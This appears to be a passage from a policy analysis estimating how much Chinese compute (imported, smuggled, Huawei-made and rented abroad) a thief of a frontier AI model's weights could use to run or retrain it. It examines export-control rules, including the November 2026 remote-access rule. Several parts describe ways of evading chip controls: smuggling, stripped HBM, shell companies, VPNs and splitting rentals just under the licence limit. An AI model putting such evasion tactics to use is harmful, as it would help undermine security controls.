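Lutnick and Kessler were talking only about the H200, whereas IDC counted every Nvidia accelerator for data centres. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same Reuters story, notes that IDC did not break the total down by product. IDC also did not state whether it included restricted chips such as the B200 and B300. Lutnick's statement and IDC's count can therefore both be right, but it is unclear which chips made up the 678,000.

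A 44% fall to 678,000 implies that IDC counted about 1.2 million Nvidia accelerators in the first half of 2025. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters report carried in Khaleej Times, gives IDC's count for the whole of 2025 as 2.2 million Nvidia accelerators out of about 4 million in China. If both reports count in the same way, Nvidia shipped about a million in the second half of 2025, when it was selling neither H20s nor H200s to China. IDC must then have been counting something else in large numbers well before anyone had a licence for the H200.

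Smuggling alone is unlikely to explain the 678,000 cards, since Epoch estimates that about 280,000 chips were smuggled in all of 2025. The most likely explanation is that most were weaker data-centre cards that American rules do not restrict, along with some smuggled chips and stock that distributors already held. This fits the finding in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI compute by rated speed, although Nvidia still leads in IDC's count of units.

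The 678,000 chips would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were all as fast as the H20, but 1.7 million if they were all B200s, which is more than the top of Epoch's range for everything smuggled up to the end of 2025. The total is probably much nearer the lower figure, but IDC's count is not enough to determine it.

### How far the stock would go

Adding ChinaTalk's figure of 460,000 legally bought H100-equivalents to Epoch's median estimate of the number smuggled gives about 1.1 million. The table compares that total with the number of chips that different uses of a stolen model would need. Where the table gives a range, the higher figure is for a model that takes ten times as much chip time per token as DeepSeek's did.

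| Use | Chips needed | Share of 1.1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 agents | 470–4,700 | under 0.5% |
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 3% |
| Chat for 600 million people | 14,000–140,000 | 1–13% |
| A million agents | 47,000–470,000 | 4–43% |
| As much research compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 | 870,000 | 79% |
| China's AI use in June 2026, official count | 410,000–4.1 million | 37–370% |

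China's foreign-made chips alone would easily be enough for spying, weapons work and a single large training run. They could also run a million agents, though this could take up to two-fifths of the stock. They would not be enough to replace the models that most of the country uses if the stolen model needed a lot of compute to run, or to support research on the scale of a leading American laboratory.

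Only part of this stock suits large training runs. Corvino notes that Chinese laboratories depend on H800s and smuggled Blackwells for their training clusters. Together, the H800s and all the smuggled chips come to about 780,000 H100-equivalents. Many of the smuggled chips arrived in small lots, and one dealer told the New York Times that customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and Zakaria is unsure how well other engineers can repair them. The small lots and uncertain repairs limit a thief who wants to train a successor to the stolen model more than one who only wants to use it.

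Most of these chips are also already in use. Corvino estimates that 237,000 are serving requests. About 50,000 of those serve businesses that build AI models into their own software. Surveillance, military and industrial systems use perhaps 45,000, though Corvino is least sure of that figure. Recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos for the app Douyin, use another 30,000. Corvino estimates that training uses about 300 million chip-hours a year across the entire country, including the five largest companies, ten smaller laboratories, and state and military projects. One training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million chip-hours, nearly a quarter of that. Corvino's training estimate is probably too low for 2026, because it is based on the size of DeepSeek's V3 run in 2024.

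On Corvino's assumptions, most of China's chips are idle at any moment, which would leave a thief plenty of spare capacity. That capacity has probably shrunk. If all the inference in Corvino's estimate had grown as fast as Chinese token use did in the first half of 2026, with no gain in efficiency, it would need about 1.7 million installed chips, close to the total inside the country. The real need is lower because chips have become more productive since then. The Chinese government could still order companies to hand over chips for a stolen model, but those companies would probably realize that something unusual was going on.

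China's stock of foreign-made chips is also shrinking as a share of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total in use grew at the same rate, a stock of 1.1 million H100-equivalents would fall from 5.5% of the world's compute to about 2% within a year. Smuggling at the pace Epoch estimates for 2025, about 480,000 H100-equivalents, would slow the decline but not stop it. Buying a million H200s under the existing licence policy would do much more to offset the decline, but that now depends largely on Beijing.

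## Chinese-made chips for running and for training models

The United States cannot use export licences to block chips that Chinese companies make in China, but it can restrict the machines and memory needed to make them. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips supply about half of the computing power in China. Most of that half comes from Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs the Ascend series. A thief could run a stolen model on these chips much more easily than train its successor on them.

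### Why running a model is easier than training one

In pre-training, each chip calculates how the weights should change based on its own share of the text. The chips then combine their results, and none can begin the next step until all have finished, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the run. One failure can stop the run until the operators restart it from the last saved copy. The chips also need fast links, or they spend much of their time waiting for one another's results.

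If each chip fails once in five years on average, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations on 32,000 H100s would lose a chip about every 80 minutes. With chips half as fast, the run would need 64,000 and lose one about every 40 minutes.

Inference divides into small independent jobs. At the same failure rate, a 176-chip unit of DeepSeek's 2025 service would have a chip fail about every ten days, and the operator could send that unit's users to another unit in the meantime. A country could run a thousand of these units in different cities with no links between them.

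Huawei's chips also come closer to Nvidia's in memory speed than in calculation speed. That favours inference, where memory speed is usually the bottleneck, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

Not every chip can run a frontier model well, though, because very large models and the KV caches of long reasoning need fast memory. A cheap chip with slow memory may be adequate for a small chatbot but nearly useless for a long task with a two-trillion-parameter model.

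### Huawei's chips in 2026

Huawei's main AI chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR is for reading input, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte the chip fetches from memory. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory and is for writing output and for training. The table compares them with three other chips, using figures from Epoch AI's detailed September 2026 study of Huawei and an earlier Epoch article, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

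| Chip | Calculation speed (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (2026) | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | 0.5 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

If a stolen model's weights fill each chip's memory, a 950DT with 96 gigabytes can read them all in 24 milliseconds, the same time an H100 takes, so each user gets up to 42 tokens a second. A 950PR takes 80 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 12 tokens a second.

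The 950 is slower than the 910C on the H100 scale. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) suggested that this could be a sign of manufacturing trouble. Epoch AI similarly attributes the drop to Huawei shrinking the two processor dies (pieces of silicon) in each chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller dies are easier to make without defects. But the 950 is about a third faster on a model that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, because the 910C doesn't directly support them.

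Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make nearly 6 million much faster chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would make 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, roughly 25 times as much. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its output would be 6% of Nvidia's.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia links 72 chips so that any one can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix system does the same with 384 chips, and its next system, due in late 2026, will connect 8,192. At that size, distant chips share slower links, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work close together. Large groups suit models that spread their experts over many chips, because those chips exchange very short messages. Huawei has not published figures showing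 how well the large system handles heavier traffic, such as the exchanges in training.

### SMIC and the four-year lag

Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest details. The United States has worked with the Netherlands since 2019 to keep those machines from China, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), Senate testimony by a Hudson Institute fellow who favours stricter controls. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes most of Huawei's processors, uses older machines and exposes the finest layers several times. This takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely.

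SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, fits 224 million with the process it uses for its latest chips. SMIC is still improving. Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights found "incremental but meaningful scaling" in a Huawei phone chip. Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to remain through 2030, because TSMC will keep improving too and China is unlikely to have its own EUV machines before then.

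SMIC also has a lower yield, or share of dies that work, than TSMC. Blablová and Rahman cite reports that fewer than half of SMIC's dies work, compared with about 90% of TSMC's. A defect usually ruins the die it lands on, so yield falls quickly as dies get bigger. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, a 400-square-millimetre die would yield about 35%, and a 665-square-millimetre die about 18%. Moving from the 665-square-millimetre die to the 400-square-millimetre one would give Huawei more than three times as many working dies per wafer.

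Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC's supply chain takes about three months for similar chips.

Epoch AI forecasts a lag of about four years because of these limits. A designer can make a chip faster by packing transistors more densely, making each die larger or putting more dies in a package. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and 970. The 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950, and the 970's process is only about 20% denser. Nearly all of the planned fourfold gain must therefore come from larger dies or more of them, and both raise the risk of defects.

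Nvidia is also building larger packages, and from denser dies. Its generation due in 2028 will reportedly stack two layers of processor silicon. Huawei has begun using its own version of stacking, called LogicFolding, in phone chips, but it plans no Ascend chip with it until 2030. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, scheduled for late 2028, to be the first Ascend close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024.

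Huawei has since brought part of its plan forward. In September 2025 it scheduled the 960 for late 2027, according to Caixin Global (2025). A year later it promised a 960DT version for the first quarter of 2027, with 288 gigabytes of memory that can be read at 9.6 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Somala and Bye (2026) took the faster plan into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, the summary of Epoch AI's study. The plan now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations, partly from redesigning the chips for calculations with fewer bits. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to lag Nvidia by about four years in both chip performance and total output.

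Huawei's four-year lag is in calculation speed. If the 960DT arrives on time, it will read memory faster than the B200 and come out a little over two years after that chip. For someone who only wants to run a stolen model, Huawei's lag is therefore shorter than four years, provided the company can get enough fast memory.

### The shortage of fast memory

Processor dies are no longer the scarcest part. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. It identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as what limits production, and Epoch AI agrees for the next few years.

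Huawei relied on foreign parts in 2025. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, which reached Huawei in breach of the controls. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in the month between the announcement of the American HBM controls in December 2024 and when they took effect. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the remainder in 2026.

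China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to make HBM. To make it, a factory thins memory dies, stacks eight or more of them and connects the layers with thousands of tiny vertical wires. One faulty layer or joint can ruin the stack. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, estimates that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies and 70% of its assembled stacks work, for an overall yield of about 25%.

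CXMT also has commercial reasons to hold back on HBM. Ordinary memory currently earns it more money, and a wafer yields over three times as much ordinary memory as HBM. The company's share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect its HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, because they think Beijing will push for it.

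Huawei has responded by designing its own memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei developed two types with CXMT, one for each version of the 950. Epoch AI thinks that the type in the 950PR is not really HBM. In a picture that supposedly shows the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM, as it would with the cheaper, slower kind used in phones and laptops.

The source of the 950DT's faster memory is less clear. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026 and that Huawei had not named its supplier. Some of the memory may be foreign. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries who send partly assembled modules to China, where companies remove the HBM and mount it on domestic chips.

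### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Published forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 range from about 120,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because analysts count different sources of memory. In the table, a 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100 and a B300 as 2.5.

| Forecast for 2026 | Memory counted | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and colleagues (September 2025) | Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
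| IFP, as Feith gives it (June 2026) | Chinese production | not given | 155,000–400,000 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Epoch AI, full forecast | All sources | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The three groups' estimates roughly agree for chips made with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI's larger total also includes 750,000 950PRs, which need no HBM; 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM; and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM. That total matches the 1.5 million chips in Huawei's own plans, as reported by the Wall Street Journal.

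IFP also divides Huawei's 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents by American production of 6.89 million to get 1–2%, while Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. The number format also affects the comparison. IFP put the American advantage in compute produced in 2026 at 21-fold when it rated Nvidia's newest chips at 8 bits and 49-fold when it rated them at 4 bits.

Epoch AI's full forecast is probably the best guide to what Huawei will ship this year. The smaller forecasts show how much of that output Huawei could repeat without foreign memory, though they leave out the 950PR. Huawei found a use for chips with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models, by separating reading input from writing output. DeepSeek's 2025 service used about 42% of its chips for reading, so a large service could split its chips evenly between the two tasks without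 much waste. If Huawei keeps making 750,000 of the slower-memory chips a year, they will add about 380,000 H100-equivalents to what its HBM supply allows.

Other Chinese companies make AI chips. Cambricon, the best known, aimed to ship about 500,000 in 2026, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. TrendForce also forecasts that foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese AI server market will fall from 34% to 21% this year (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). These companies need the same scarce memory as Huawei and also rely largely on SMIC, so each chip they make may leave less memory and manufacturing capacity for Huawei.

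### Models on Ascend

Chinese companies have used Ascends far more for running models than for training them. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. A year later, iFlytek followed it with a reasoning model, Spark X1. Huawei has also trained models, but by mid-2025 its publicly known runs had used only several thousand chips. Six thousand 910Cs working as efficiently as H100s would do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a seventh of the 10²⁶ threshold.

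DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had sent similar teams to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to move their training code to its chips. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, says in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that developers have begun training some newer models on domestic chips. But Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese companies still relied on Nvidia for the largest runs.

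Chinese-made chips have done much better at inference than at training. DeepSeek's V4, released in 2026, ran well on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips on launch day, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*. DeepSeek told customers that it would cut prices further once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume.

Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that 16,000 Ascends could process 6.9 trillion tokens a day with V4 Pro, counting input and output. That is about 430 million tokens per chip per day, the rate DeepSeek reached on H800s in 2025 with a much smaller model. The estimate is calculated rather than measured, and it depends on how much of the input repeats earlier text.

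In December 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its M4 model writes 1,589 tokens a second per chip on the 950DT. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) compares this with other companies' models on Nvidia's GB300. MiniMax moves much of the KV cache from HBM to ordinary solid-state drives, which leaves room for more users. Because the comparison involves different models, it mostly shows how well developers can design a model for the chip they have, whereas a thief gets a model that somebody else designed for other chips.

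Supplies of the 950DT were still small in late 2026. Huawei scheduled its Ascend 950 cloud service to open in China on 30 September and elsewhere on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first cluster of 950DTs began operating in mid-November and cost $150 million, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 a chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips.

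DeepSeek's plans are far larger. Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that it wants a cluster that draws a gigawatt. Tech Buzz China puts the power use of 16,000 current Ascends at 23 megawatts. If each 950DT draws about as much power as a current Ascend, a gigawatt would run roughly 700,000 of them, more than twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Moving a stolen model to a different chip

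Any chip with enough memory can hold the weights, but the program that uses them is harder to get working. Nvidia has refined its CUDA software for nearly two decades, while developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented.

A thief's engineers would first have to write a program that does the model's calculations in the right order, either from stolen code or by working out the design from the weights. They would then need fast Ascend versions of the operations the model uses most. If the victim stored the weights in a number format that the Ascend doesn't support, the engineers would have to convert them, perhaps to a larger format that takes more memory. They would also have to divide the model among the chips differently, because a layout for 72 tightly linked Nvidia chips may run slowly on Huawei's network.

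A model written for Nvidia chips would be the easiest to move. Chinese engineers know CUDA, and Huawei designed the 950 to support the way CUDA programs run many calculations in parallel. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code and connected it to the standard tools for building and serving models. The guide for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, covers Ascends, but its instructions for one model include setting about a dozen technical options first.

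Google's and Amazon's chips use their own software, and few people in China have worked with either. Code stolen with a model built for these chips would be less useful because the thief would have to rewrite more of it. Google also connects thousands of its chips in a three-dimensional grid, so a model that takes advantage of that network would need a new layout on other hardware. But the mathematics would be the same, and a group with the weights and a description of the design can write a new program without the original code.

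Engineers porting a model can make mistakes without noticing. According to China AI Dispatch, Nvidia's own server software corrupted V4's intermediate results for nine days until SemiAnalysis supplied a correction. A thief could check for such mistakes by comparing the ported model's answers with those of the victim's public service. If the victim had not released the model, the thief would need to run another copy on smuggled Nvidia chips for comparison.

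Shan and colleagues found that AMD's engineers needed 26 days to get V4 Pro running well. A secret project with an undocumented model might therefore take a few months. The stolen model could write much of the new code itself, so the delay will probably shrink as models improve.

Training on the new chips would take longer to get right. The thief would also need programs for the backward calculations, for combining results across thousands of chips and for recovering from failures. A small numerical error that hardly affects one answer can build up over weeks of training and spoil the weights. Huawei has had the most trouble in these areas. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly as Chinese laboratories use it more and report its faults, but still judges it to be years behind CUDA.

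### What a thief could do with them

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 750,000 Ascend chips with fast memory in 2026. Each reads its memory about as fast as an H800. Ten thousand agents using a stolen model would need 470 of these chips if the model takes as much chip time per token as DeepSeek's did, or 4,700 if it takes ten times as much. Either number is less than 1% of the year's production. A million agents would need 6% of it at the lower rate, or 63% at the higher one. Replacing the models that the whole country uses would take 4 to 12 million chips at the higher rate, which is at least five times the year's production.

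By 2028 Huawei should be able to support more inference without foreign memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM to provide the memory speed of 2.8 million H100s that year, up from 0.3 million in 2026. The same million agents would then need 17% of a year's output, even in the more demanding case. But in calculation speed, the 2028 output would equal only about a million H100s, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers provide. That would cost over $40 billion and still leave Huawei's output at 11% of Nvidia's.

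Training a successor on Chinese chips is possible in theory. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 64,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips if they worked as efficiently as H100s, or 128,000 at half the efficiency. That is 20% to 40% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But nobody is publicly known to have completed a run close to that size on Ascends, and a thief with 32,000 good Nvidia chips would have little reason to try.

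The larger obstacle is compute for experiments. Huawei's entire output for 2026 comes to about as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025, and Chinese laboratories have to share it with everyone else in the country who wants to run a model.

How many AI chips China can make in 2030 depends mostly on memory. In an optimistic scenario, Epoch AI assumes that China will start 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and devote 30% of them to HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That one year's output could serve as much AI use as China had in June 2026, even with a model that took ten times as much computing power to run. Several laboratories could also train very large models at once, if the software had improved enough. Nvidia is expected to produce about seven times Huawei's 2030 output in 2028. A Chinese laboratory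 that stole a model in 2030 would therefore probably have enough chips to use it widely, but fewer than its American competitors for developing the next one.

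## Running a stolen model on chips rented in other countries

A company in Shanghai can use American chips without importing them by renting them in Malaysia or Japan and sending them work over a network. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute includes about a million H100-equivalents rented this way, roughly as many as all the foreign-made chips inside the country. American law allowed nearly all of this until November 2026. A thief could run a stolen model on rented chips without China having to make or smuggle them, but the model would sit on machines that belong to someone else.

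### Why renting was not an export

Export rules apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border or change hands. When a Malaysian company buys a server and rents it to a customer in Shanghai, the server stays in Malaysia and only the customer's data travel between the two countries. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

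The 2023 licence requirement for exporting chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did not cover rentals. A subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could rent the same chips from a local owner without a licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated the requirement in May, it told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to halt ongoing operations.

BIS could have restricted rentals by approving chip exports on condition that the buyer turned away Chinese customers. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Tan (2026) points out that the agency had historically left this power unused. Tan suggests that Washington may have held back because renting let it see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business for American firms and left it something to threaten later. In January 2026 BIS did attach such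 a condition to licences for the H200. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users, and applicants to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

### What Chinese companies have rented

In the largest contract Tan describes, the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. These have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 77 days.

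INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. Tan considers that enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. The gap may be smaller. If the chips were B200s, they were equivalent to about 5,750 H100s, a sixth of the number needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and could have completed a run of 10²⁵ operations in 50 days.

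Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new computing capacity on contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

One company tried to avoid drawing attention to the chips it rented abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives of 80 terabytes. They carried 4.8 petabytes of training data in total, because sending it over the internet without attracting attention would have taken too long. Their company had rented 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.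 It had signed an earlier rental agreement through its Singaporean subsidiary, but after Singapore tightened its scrutiny of AI exports, the data centre asked the company to register in Malaysia instead.

Bringing a finished model home would be much easier than taking the data out. A two-terabyte model would fill a fortieth of one of those drives, or take about four and a half hours to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. A thief who wanted to run a stolen model of that size in Malaysia would have to send only those two terabytes.

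The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. When Nvidia checked the Singaporean cloud company's sites, it did not find about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. Such rentals were probably legal at the time, but sending the missing chips to China would have been smuggling.

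*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over ties to that executive, days before the government issued its rule on remote access, and has since returned. The $12 billion figure does not show how many of Megaspeed's chips Chinese customers used.

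Estimates of the total vary widely because of such gaps. ChinaTalk estimates rented compute at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, with a central figure of one million. The Tencent, INF Tech and Malaysian contracts add up to at most 49,000, or about 5% of the central figure, so the estimate depends almost entirely on contracts whose size is unknown. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That figure covers chips inside the country, so it does not narrow the range for rented ones.

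### The November 2026 rule

The rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 contains two new licence requirements. (Its text has "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's term.)

Anyone who sends advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a higher than normal risk of chips being diverted there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

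The other requirement applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Tencent's contract in Japan shows why BIS needed both requirements, since Japan is not one of the five countries.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS applies the limit to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as one system. If an operator sets aside 400 H100s for Chinese customers at each of two linked sites, neither site exceeds 12 million TPP, but together they provide 12.6 million, so the operator's supplier needs a licence.

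The operator's duties continue after the chips arrive. If it starts with Japanese customers and later takes on enough Chinese ones to pass the limit, the operator itself needs a licence. US export law treats a change in an item's use or user as a new transfer, even if the item never moves. This lets BIS regulate rentals through the chips rather than directly.

Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that plan to buy more chips, but weaker for those that don't.

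BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so some large rentals may continue. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick videos or products, because it does not consider them the same threat to security. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips for TikTok's recommendations, but the data centre would have to make sure ByteDance used them for nothing else.

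The customer-based requirement applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the use. Under American export law, that includes being aware that the use is highly probable or deliberately avoiding finding out. BIS also expects suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. But a supplier that asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies has probably not broken the rule. Tan notes that customers can deceive suppliers by hiding their real owners behind anonymous shell companies, hiding their location with virtual private networks, or dividing a large job among several data centres.

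Within two weeks of the rule, Nvidia had told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and banks had put related loans on hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the SemiAnalysis article. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled. Much of that business could return once BIS starts issuing licences.

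### What fits under the limit

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or 200 GB300s. The Tencent contract is about 45 times the limit, INF Tech's is about seven times, and the Malaysian one is at least three times if its servers held H100s or better. The table compares the limit with the chips needed for different uses of a stolen model. The higher figures are for a model that needs ten times as much chip time per token as DeepSeek's did.

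| Use | H100-class chips | Multiple of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy of a two-trillion-parameter model | 25–300 | under 0.4 |
| 10,000 agents | 470–4,700 | 0.6–6 |
| Chat for 600 million people | 14,000–140,000 | 18–180 |
| A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 42 |
| A million agents | 47,000–470,000 | 62–620 |

A cyber unit with 1,000 agents fits easily, since even the inefficient arrangement of 256 B200s for 1,000 simultaneous requests comes to about 9 million TPP. Fine-tuning also fits, since 760 H100s could train a two-trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens in under 40 minutes. For a round of reinforcement learning on a million short problems, the same chips could generate the attempts in 3 to 26 days, and might need about as long again to score them and train on the results. A chat service for somewhere between 3 million and 33 million people would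 also fit.

Because TPP ignores memory speed, a customer who rents H200s instead of H100s can run somewhat more under the same limit.

A customer can also rent just under the limit in each of several unconnected data centres. Seven such rentals would provide enough chips to run 10,000 agents, even with the more demanding model. Splitting the chips this way works well for inference but badly for a large training run. BIS might argue that a customer who spreads users across several sites has linked those sites. Morrison Foerster considers the counting method one of the main issues for companies to raise with BIS before comments close on 19 January 2027.

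In practice, the limit falls between uses that need hundreds of chips and those that need tens of thousands, so it is far more effective against a thief who wants to train a successor than against one who only wants to use the stolen model. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects a similar pattern for Chinese laboratories in general, which may train their models at home and run them abroad.

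### Doubts about authority and enforcement

BIS put the rule into force under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without first asking for comments, a route that Johnson notes agencies often reserve for emergencies. The rule's weakest part legally is probably its treatment of earlier data-centre deals, because BIS had advised for more than a decade that selling computing capacity was not an export. An operator that bought its chips legally and has not moved them can also readily argue that it transferred nothing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's new statements about the legal status of earlier deals "significant but contestable". The Wiley alert describes the change more modestly, as a much narrower version of the old exception.

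*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to enforce it, and Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office that checks on physical shipments already stretched the agency thin. Much of the work will therefore fall to the data centres, which lose money each time they refuse a customer. In response, the government also threatens to restrict imports from host countries that tolerate evasion, or to tighten the export rules for them.

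Congress could settle part of the legal question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would define remote access to controlled chips as an export. BIS could then regulate rentals directly and impose civil and criminal penalties on cloud companies that broke the rules. The act would also cover data centres inside the United States, whereas BIS's November rule applies to overseas ones. A sale between American companies within the country is not an export, so Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States.

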